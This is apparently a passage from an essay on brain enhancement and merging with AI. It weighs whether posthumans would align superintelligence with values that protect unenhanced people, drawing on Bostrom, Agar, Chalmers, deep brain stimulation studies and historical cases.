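Cvitkovic proposes creating the most beneficial or protective devices before more dangerous ones arrive. This approach, which he calls differential neurotechnology development, applies Bostrom's principle of differential technological development to the brain. He estimates that the world spends about $4 billion a year developing neurotechnology for the brain and spinal cord, excluding drugs, but he found almost no work with this stated aim except Neuralink's.

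He suggests spending less than $100,000 on forecasts of which devices are coming, or on setting up a patent pool, in which companies share rights to inventions so that no single firm can block the others. Larger grants could fund open-source software, which outsiders can inspect, and new companies that build protective devices. He expects a typical device to take about 30 years to go from its first demonstration in people to wide use. He thinks a concerted effort could make some devices useful for AI safety in 10 to 20 years, since a device for studying human values might need only a few users.

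Cvitkovic thinks read-only devices might avoid most of the danger that an AI could manipulate people through their implants. One of Rafferty's readers suggested promoting good read-only devices that don't require surgery, so that fewer consumers would want implants. A device with no circuits for stimulating the brain is safer in this respect than one whose software keeps those circuits switched off, because they could still be turned on.

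But a read-only device would still give a secret police force much of what it wanted, because improvements that helped safety researchers learn people's values would also help interrogators learn their loyalties. Users would have some protection if the device processed the signals internally and sent out only what they chose to share, as long as they could refuse to wear it.

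## Would posthumans and their AI serve human interests?

Suppose that enhancement turned out to be medically safe and that no government abused it. Many of its supporters would then expect posthumans, being so much more capable, to build AI that is good for everyone. That expectation combines three claims:

- Posthumans could align a superintelligent AI.
- They would align it with their own values.
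- Those values would protect people who stay unenhanced.

Advocates of intelligence amplification mostly argue that smarter people could align AI. If they could, they would probably give it their own goals, since few people want to build a machine that works against them, although a posthuman employee might give it her employer's goals instead. But an AI that shares its makers' goals could still be bad for everyone else. On a modern chicken farm, a computer controls the light, heat and feed in a shed of perhaps 30,000 birds, and it reliably does what the farmer wants. She may be generous to her neighbours and devoted to her children, but she still sends the birds to slaughter at about six weeks old because she gives their interests very little weight.

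Suppose, with invented numbers, that posthumans have a 90% chance of being able to align AI, a 90% chance of then aligning it with their own values, and a 60% chance that those values would protect unenhanced people. The chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 49%. Unenhanced people might also be safe if posthumans let everyone help choose the AI's goals, but posthumans would probably do that only if they already cared about unenhanced people.

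### Reasons to expect decent posthumans

George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi predicted that a posthuman species would probably regard ordinary people as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter", and that ordinary people might attack first out of fear. They therefore wanted the law to treat inheritable genetic changes as crimes against humanity. Bostrom partly answers them in his 2005 defence of posthuman dignity.

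Bostrom replies that every society risks one group deciding to enslave or kill another, and that laws and institutions exist to prevent this. They already protect people of very unequal strength and intelligence. He points out that the tallest 90% of the population could in principle wipe out the shortest 10% but don't. He also thinks a continuous range of people with different enhancements, overlapping with the unenhanced, is more likely than two separate species.

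The comparison with height is less reassuring than it seems. Tall people have short children and short friends, and they would struggle without the shortest tenth of the world's nurses, drivers and farmers. Posthumans with an obedient superintelligence might not need anyone else's work. In that case, unenhanced people would lose influence as *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. Bostrom himself makes an exception for beings so capable that one or a few of them could take over the planet. He says that anyone who wants to create such a being has an obligation to ensure it has humane inclinations and no psychopathic tendencies. A posthuman in command of a superintelligence would surely fall under that exception.

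Freedom of choice might help people keep their values. Bostrom wants individuals to follow their own consciences in choosing enhancements. In his view, the inhabitants of Huxley's *Brave New World* are wretched because their rulers deliberately stunt their minds, which is the opposite of enhancement. Someone who decides for herself can refuse a drug that would make her callous, if she knows about the effect beforehand. But her freedom does little to protect other people if she chooses something like Cvitkovic's imagined device, which raises earnings but reduces empathy.

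Bostrom also observes that a hunter-gatherer might already consider modern people posthuman, yet their new abilities haven't made them base or unworthy. Modern people still love their children, tell jokes and mourn their dead. But the example also supports the pessimists, because farming and industrial societies have taken most of the land where hunter-gatherers once lived, often while professing humane values.

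Finally, Bostrom thinks that moral concern can keep widening. Western societies came to grant full moral status to men without property, to women and to non-white people, and he sees no reason why including posthumans should lower anyone else's status. He adds that posthumans might reach a moral excellence beyond that of any present human. But unenhanced people would find it hard to tell moral insight from value drift, because both would look like disagreement. One rough check is whether those who reach a new moral conclusion stand to lose by it. A slave owner who decides that slavery is wrong stands to lose a fortune, so his change of mind is more credible than that of a posthuman who decides that ordinary people need less land and who could gain that land.

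### How the values of merged people could change

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics who wants people to merge with machines, doubts that those who did would keep human values. Surgeons implanted an array of 100 electrodes in the nerves of his arm. He used it to control a robotic hand over the internet between New York and England, sense force from its fingertips, and exchange simple signals with his wife's nervous system. In *Cyborg morals, cyborg values, cyborg ethics*, Warwick (2003) warned that cyborgs might act against humanity's interests. In an interview for The Irish Times' *Where man and machine will meet*, he asked, "why should augmented humans listen to what humans have to say?"

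Warwick (2016) argues in *Transhumanism* that someone who wears glasses, even glasses with a computer in them, is still an autonomous human. But if a computer forms part of her brain, he says, her moral decisions no longer have a purely human source, and if the computer is on a network, she may become a mere node in it. Warwick wonders whether such people would see humans as humans now see cows or chimpanzees. He would be content with this if he were one of the enhanced, but he recognises that people who wanted to stay human might not be.

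The electrodes in Warwick's arm can't test this, because they weren't in the parts of the brain that make moral decisions. A machine part also doesn't necessarily change a person's values. If an artificial neuron did exactly what the old one did, its owner would want what she wanted before. Her values would drift only if something worked differently. For example, a device might dampen an emotion that had restrained her, or she might spend her days linked to other merged people and gradually adopt their opinions.

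New abilities could also make her old interests seem dull. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, who once defended genetic enhancement, now opposes its more radical forms. In *Humanity's end*, he argues that what makes an experience valuable depends partly on one's species, which gives people a strong reason to remain human. According to Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, Agar's main objection is that there is no evidence that posthumans would share human values, relationships or culture. Bostrom expects posthumans to still enjoy quantum physics and chess. Agar sees no basis for this, and Bronstein agrees, remarking that few people much enjoy what chimpanzees do, such as picking lice out of one another's hair.

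But people can lose an interest and still care about those who have it. A father may find peekaboo tedious after five minutes and still give up sleep for his baby. His devotion has deep biological roots, and an enhanced person would be safe to be around only if her enhancements preserved something similar.

Small changes can add up even if each seems acceptable. Suppose people upgrade their minds repeatedly, and each upgrade has a 95% chance of preserving their commitment to protecting unenhanced people. The chance that the commitment survives 14 upgrades is 0.95¹⁴, or just under half.

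An AI could either worsen this drift in values or help prevent it. If it kept adjusting its goals to match its owners' current values, its goals would drift along with those values. If it held permanently to the values of the first generation, it would stop the drift but preserve that generation's moral mistakes. An AI built on the moral views of 1750, for instance, might still defend slavery. Posthumans would need some way to let values improve without letting them decay, so they would need a view about which changes are improvements.

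### What competition would reward

Even if the first posthumans had excellent values, other kinds of posthuman might multiply faster. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes two ways competition could eliminate what people care about while technology kept advancing.

In the first scenario, uploaded people learn to rent parts of other minds. Someone who needs to do her accounts hires an arithmetic module and lets her own ability lapse. Later she hires a module for language, and eventually one that examines her goals and manages her life. People who prefer to do their own thinking are less efficient, so competitors drive them out. In the end the economy might consist of modules in combinations that look nothing like a human mind, with nobody conscious left to enjoy the wealth. Bostrom calls this, in a sense, "an uninhabited society". He doesn't object to conscious minds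 made of silicon, but he fears that these combinations might not be conscious.

In his other scenario, the workers remain conscious but do nothing except work. The most successful might be those who spend every hour improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output, with no time for love, music or games.

These activities survive at present partly because people don't try to have as many descendants as possible. A man who did would donate to every sperm bank he could. People also reproduce slowly, so the economy has been able to grow faster than the population, which leaves a surplus for leisure. Uploads could make adult copies of themselves, doubling their population in days or less, until incomes fell to the minimum needed to keep running. Bostrom doubts that art and humour would last as ways of showing off one's talents, as a peacock's tail shows off its health, because uploads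 could reproduce without courtship and auditors could inspect a mind directly instead of judging it by such displays. He notes that lenders already judge borrowers by their bank statements rather than by signs of wealth such as Rolex watches.

This could be a disaster even if the people who valued such things survived. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they start as 99% of the population and grow by 1% a year, while single-minded workers start as 1% and grow by 5%. The workers catch up after about 118 years. After about 237 years, the original group is more than ten times its original size but makes up only 1% of the population. It might then have trouble protecting its property, and the workers would have used up resources across space that could have supported richer lives.

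Bostrom doesn't claim that either scenario will happen, and roughly human minds may prove to be the most efficient. But he argues that good intentions won't be enough if competition does lead to either one. Preventing anyone from developing the wrong traits might require a society with no experiments or learning, and some people alive today would happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. He therefore suggests taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that still enjoy things. A country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, so he thinks the policy would need a "singleton", a world order with one highest decision-making power, which might be a democratic world government, a powerful AI or a stable alliance.

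A singleton would suit unenhanced people only if it protected them too. A power strong enough to control the evolution of every mind could also make a dictatorship permanent, which is what Rafferty fears brain implants could do. So whether a singleton is a good remedy for competition depends heavily on the values of whoever sets it up. If posthumans set it up, they must already have values that would protect everyone.

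### Whether posthumans would matter more

Competition might lead posthumans to disregard ordinary people, and Agar fears they might even be justified in doing so. *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (Agar, 2012) argues that there could be "post-persons" with a higher moral status than persons, and that people should not risk creating them.

Most people think that a stone has no moral status, a sheep has some and a person has more, so they may accept killing a sheep for food but not a person. Agar doubts that persons must have the highest possible status. Nobody can say exactly what a higher status would consist of, but that doesn't rule it out, since a sheep couldn't say what persons have either. If post-persons did have a higher status, they might be entitled to sacrifice ordinary people for a large enough benefit, as medical researchers now sacrifice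 mice.

According to Bronstein, he also points out that posthumans with very long lives would have more years to lose, and therefore a stronger practical reason to test treatments on people with shorter lives. Suppose an experiment would save a posthuman who expected to live another 1,000 years but kill subjects who each expected to live another 40. Someone who simply added up the years would approve of the experiment as long as it killed fewer than 25 subjects.

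Allen Buchanan thinks greater ability does not by itself give a being higher moral status, as David DeGrazia summarises in *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status* (2012). For Buchanan, moral status has a threshold, which a being reaches by being accountable for reasons. Roughly, this means she can give reasons for what she does and respond to other people's. A brilliant judge does this better than a tired bus driver, but killing the driver is just as wrong as killing the judge. On this view, a posthuman might deserve to be chosen as a judge over other candidates, but she would have no stronger right to life than anyone else.

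Buchanan's threshold seems a better account of equality than a scale of ability, because a scale would already rank living people. Agar can reply that someone who defends a threshold between dogs and people can't easily rule out another one above people. But even if Buchanan is right, he has shown only how posthumans should treat people, not how they would. In 1826 Thomas Jefferson wrote that most of mankind had not been born with saddles on their backs, nor a favoured few "booted and spurred" to ride them. Agar once used this image to describe what posthumans might do to humans. Jefferson himself enslaved more than 600 people over his lifetime, which suggests that holding the right belief can do little to protect others.

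Ingmar Persson, who called for moral enhancement with Julian Savulescu, objects to Agar on different grounds. In *Could it be permissible to prevent the existence of morally enhanced people?*, he argues that only morally impermissible harm gives people a reason to prevent posthumans from existing. Posthumans with improved morals would be unlikely to do that kind of harm. This offers little reassurance to people who would be harmed permissibly. Someone can lose her home to a justified flood-defence scheme, and unenhanced people, unlike her, might never be compensated.

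Persson also objects, in *Is Agar biased against ‘post-persons’?* (2013), that Agar is biased in favour of ordinary persons. If post-persons matter more, their gains should count too, and a world containing them might be better overall. That would be a good reason to create them, but it wouldn't show that they would serve human interests, because a world can be better overall and still be worse for most of the people now living in it.

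### Whether a merged person would survive

People who could become posthuman might worry less about how posthumans would treat unenhanced people. The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that anyone could count on becoming one. In *Artificial You* (2019), she imagines a shop that sells brain enhancements and asks how many a customer could buy and still be the same person. She also asks whether the enhanced customer would be conscious, since nobody knows whether microchips can support experience.

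Many transhumanists think a person is essentially a pattern, so she survives if a machine preserves the way her mind works. Schneider sees two problems with this view. First, a computer could run the same pattern twice, and two separate people can't both be the original. Second, merging with AI is meant to change the pattern, so people who hold this view need to say which changes a person wouldn't survive, and nobody has a convincing rule.

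Chalmers defends survival by imagining gradual replacement, in which tiny machines replace someone's neurons one at a time, each doing exactly what the old neuron did. Because every part behaves as before, the person does too, and she still says that she is conscious. If her consciousness disappeared suddenly, a single neuron would have made the difference, which seems very unlikely. If it faded, she might at some point see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that the roses were red. Chalmers finds this implausible too, so he concludes that her consciousness would probably remain throughout.

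Chalmers makes a similar argument about identity. If a surgeon replaced 1% of Dave's brain each month, it is natural to think that he would still be Dave after each replacement. If so, he would still be Dave after 100 months, with no biological brain left. Chalmers also takes the opposite argument seriously. If a machine scanned Dave without harming him and started a digital copy, most people would say that the man who was scanned was Dave and the copy wasn't. It is hard to see why destroying that man should turn the copy into him. Chalmers would hesitate before a procedure that destroyed his brain all at once, but would be happy to choose a gradual one.

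Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive being destroyed and recreated. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers about a teleporter that destroys a traveller and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere out of new matter. In the survey, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31% that she dies.

Schneider responds to the gradual replacement argument that nobody may ever be able to build parts that work exactly like neurons. A thought experiment about perfect duplicates doesn't show what real chips would do. She suggests a test in which surgeons replace a small part of the brain that supports consciousness with a chip, then ask the patient whether any experience is missing. The test could reveal a bad chip but couldn't confirm a good one, because a chip that perfectly reproduced the old part's effects would make the patient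 say nothing had changed even if something had. Chalmers predicts that most people will come to believe in uploading once friends who have had partial replacements seem normal. But those friends would seem normal whether or not the replacements preserved consciousness, so that belief would be weak evidence that they did.

In Chalmers's example, Dave's new parts take over what his old ones did, but someone who merges with a superintelligence, as Musk and Sutskever want, gets parts that do things her brain never did. Those parts might gradually make most of her decisions, much as Bostrom's uploads hand over their decisions to hired modules. Chalmers thinks that a person could also survive enhancement if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at every stage. That would be hard for someone trying to keep up with an AI that improves every few months.

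Linking people to one another raises the same difficulty, because if a village of 300 became one mind, it would be hard to say whether 300 people had survived. Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, suggests that large groups of people with connected brains might merge into a single entity, and that personal identity could then lose its meaning. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) draws on science fiction to imagine mergers continuing until one person is left.

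Merging saves a person from AI if the merged being is conscious and is still that person. If it is conscious but is someone else, the original person has died and left a successor. If it isn't conscious, she has died and nobody has replaced her, however well the machine carries on her work. An outside observer who looked only at behaviour couldn't tell these cases apart.

Émile Torres, in Truthdig, argues that merging would mean extinction even if it went as Altman hopes, because *Homo sapiens* would no longer exist if everyone became software. Torres calls Altman a pro-extinctionist, someone who thinks posthumans should replace humanity, and mentions that Altman signed up with the startup Nectome to have his brain digitised after his death.

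A species could disappear without anyone dying. If Chalmers is right that people can survive gradual uploading, everyone alive could upload and survive, leaving no biological humans. Someone who cares mainly about individuals might see nothing wrong with that. Agar would still see an important loss, because he values human relationships and culture for their own sake.

Torres is more persuasive about those who refuse to merge or never get the chance. Most people wouldn't want to become software, Torres says, and the billionaires controlling the technology would have little reason to offer it to the poor. Torres also claims that, according to Altman, merged people and AI would enslave everyone else. But Altman said in a 2016 interview that in any version without a merge, "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us". He was describing a world where nobody merged, so the quotation doesn't show that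 he expects merged people to enslave the rest, though it also gives no reason to think they wouldn't.

### What people with brain stimulators report

Nobody has observed a posthuman, so the only evidence comes from analogies. One is deep brain stimulation, which made one Dutch patient manic and gave another a passion for Johnny Cash. In *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease* (2006), Michael Schüpbach and colleagues followed 29 patients for 18 to 24 months after surgery. Their movement had improved greatly, but 19 said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves, and one said she felt like an electronic doll. Some patients in other studies have wondered whether a new trait was really theirs or came from the device.

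Carers may notice personality changes that patients miss. Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *Subjectively perceived personality and mood changes associated with subthalamic stimulation*, interviewed people with Parkinson's disease and their carers. Six of 27 patients thought their own personality had changed, while ten of 23 carers thought the patient's had. The groups were small, and a carer may mistake a change in mood for a change in character. But the difference is a reason not to rely on merged people to report their own value drift.

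Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen think ethicists have greatly exaggerated these effects. In *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* (2018), they reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found many claims about changes to personality, identity and agency but very few studies that had collected evidence of them. Jonathan Pugh and colleagues replied in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (2018) that this finding weakens the claim that such changes occur but doesn't refute it. Nobody has a trustworthy figure for how often the changes happen because there are too few good studies, but that shortage doesn't show that they are rare.

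The cause of these personality changes is also uncertain. Parkinson's disease can itself change someone's personality, doctors usually reduce the patient's medication after surgery, and a man who suddenly no longer needs his wife's care may behave differently for that reason alone. Someone who sought enhancement would start out healthy and might welcome changes that alarm a patient.

Deep brain stimulation therefore shows that implants can change people unintentionally, but it gives no reason to think that enhancement would make them crueller or kinder. Researchers could investigate this by asking patients before and after surgery how much they would give to a stranger, and asking the same questions of similar patients still waiting for an operation.

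### How stronger groups have treated weaker ones

History offers more evidence of how people treat those they can dominate, though anyone can choose examples to suit their case. In 1835, about 900 Māori from mainland New Zealand landed in the Chatham Islands, home to some 1,700 Moriori. Both peoples descended from the same Polynesian settlers. The Moriori had a long-standing law against killing, and their council decided to offer peace and share what they had. The newcomers killed perhaps 300 of them and enslaved the rest. By the early 1860s, after years of forced labour and disease, only 101 Moriori were left. Neither their good conduct nor the ancestry they had shared with the Māori a few centuries earlier protected them.

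Around the same time, Britain's Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire. The enslaved had no votes, and the law cost British taxpayers £20 million, a huge sum at the time. This supports Bostrom, because many people in a powerful country had come to care about distant strangers. But the money went to the slave owners, and a large revolt in Jamaica in the winter of 1831–32 had shown that keeping slavery would also harm Britain. Unenhanced people might be unable to do similar harm to posthumans who mistreated them.

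In all these cases both sides were human, had similar abilities, and could learn each other's languages and have children together. The history may therefore make posthumans look more dangerous or kinder than they would be. It shows that closely related groups can treat each other terribly and that a dominant group can give up some of its power, but not which is more likely when the gap in ability is much wider.

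Chimpanzees are a closer comparison in that respect, and Agar uses them to question the sociologist James Hughes's hope that humans, apes and posthumans will share the same rights. Agar notes that even animal-rights activists put people first in an emergency. Human concern for chimpanzees has nevertheless grown without any pressure from them. In 2015 the US National Institutes of Health announced that it would retire its last research chimpanzees, four years after an expert panel had found most such research unnecessary. People have been much slower to stop clearing the forests where wild chimpanzees live, because they still want the timber and farmland.
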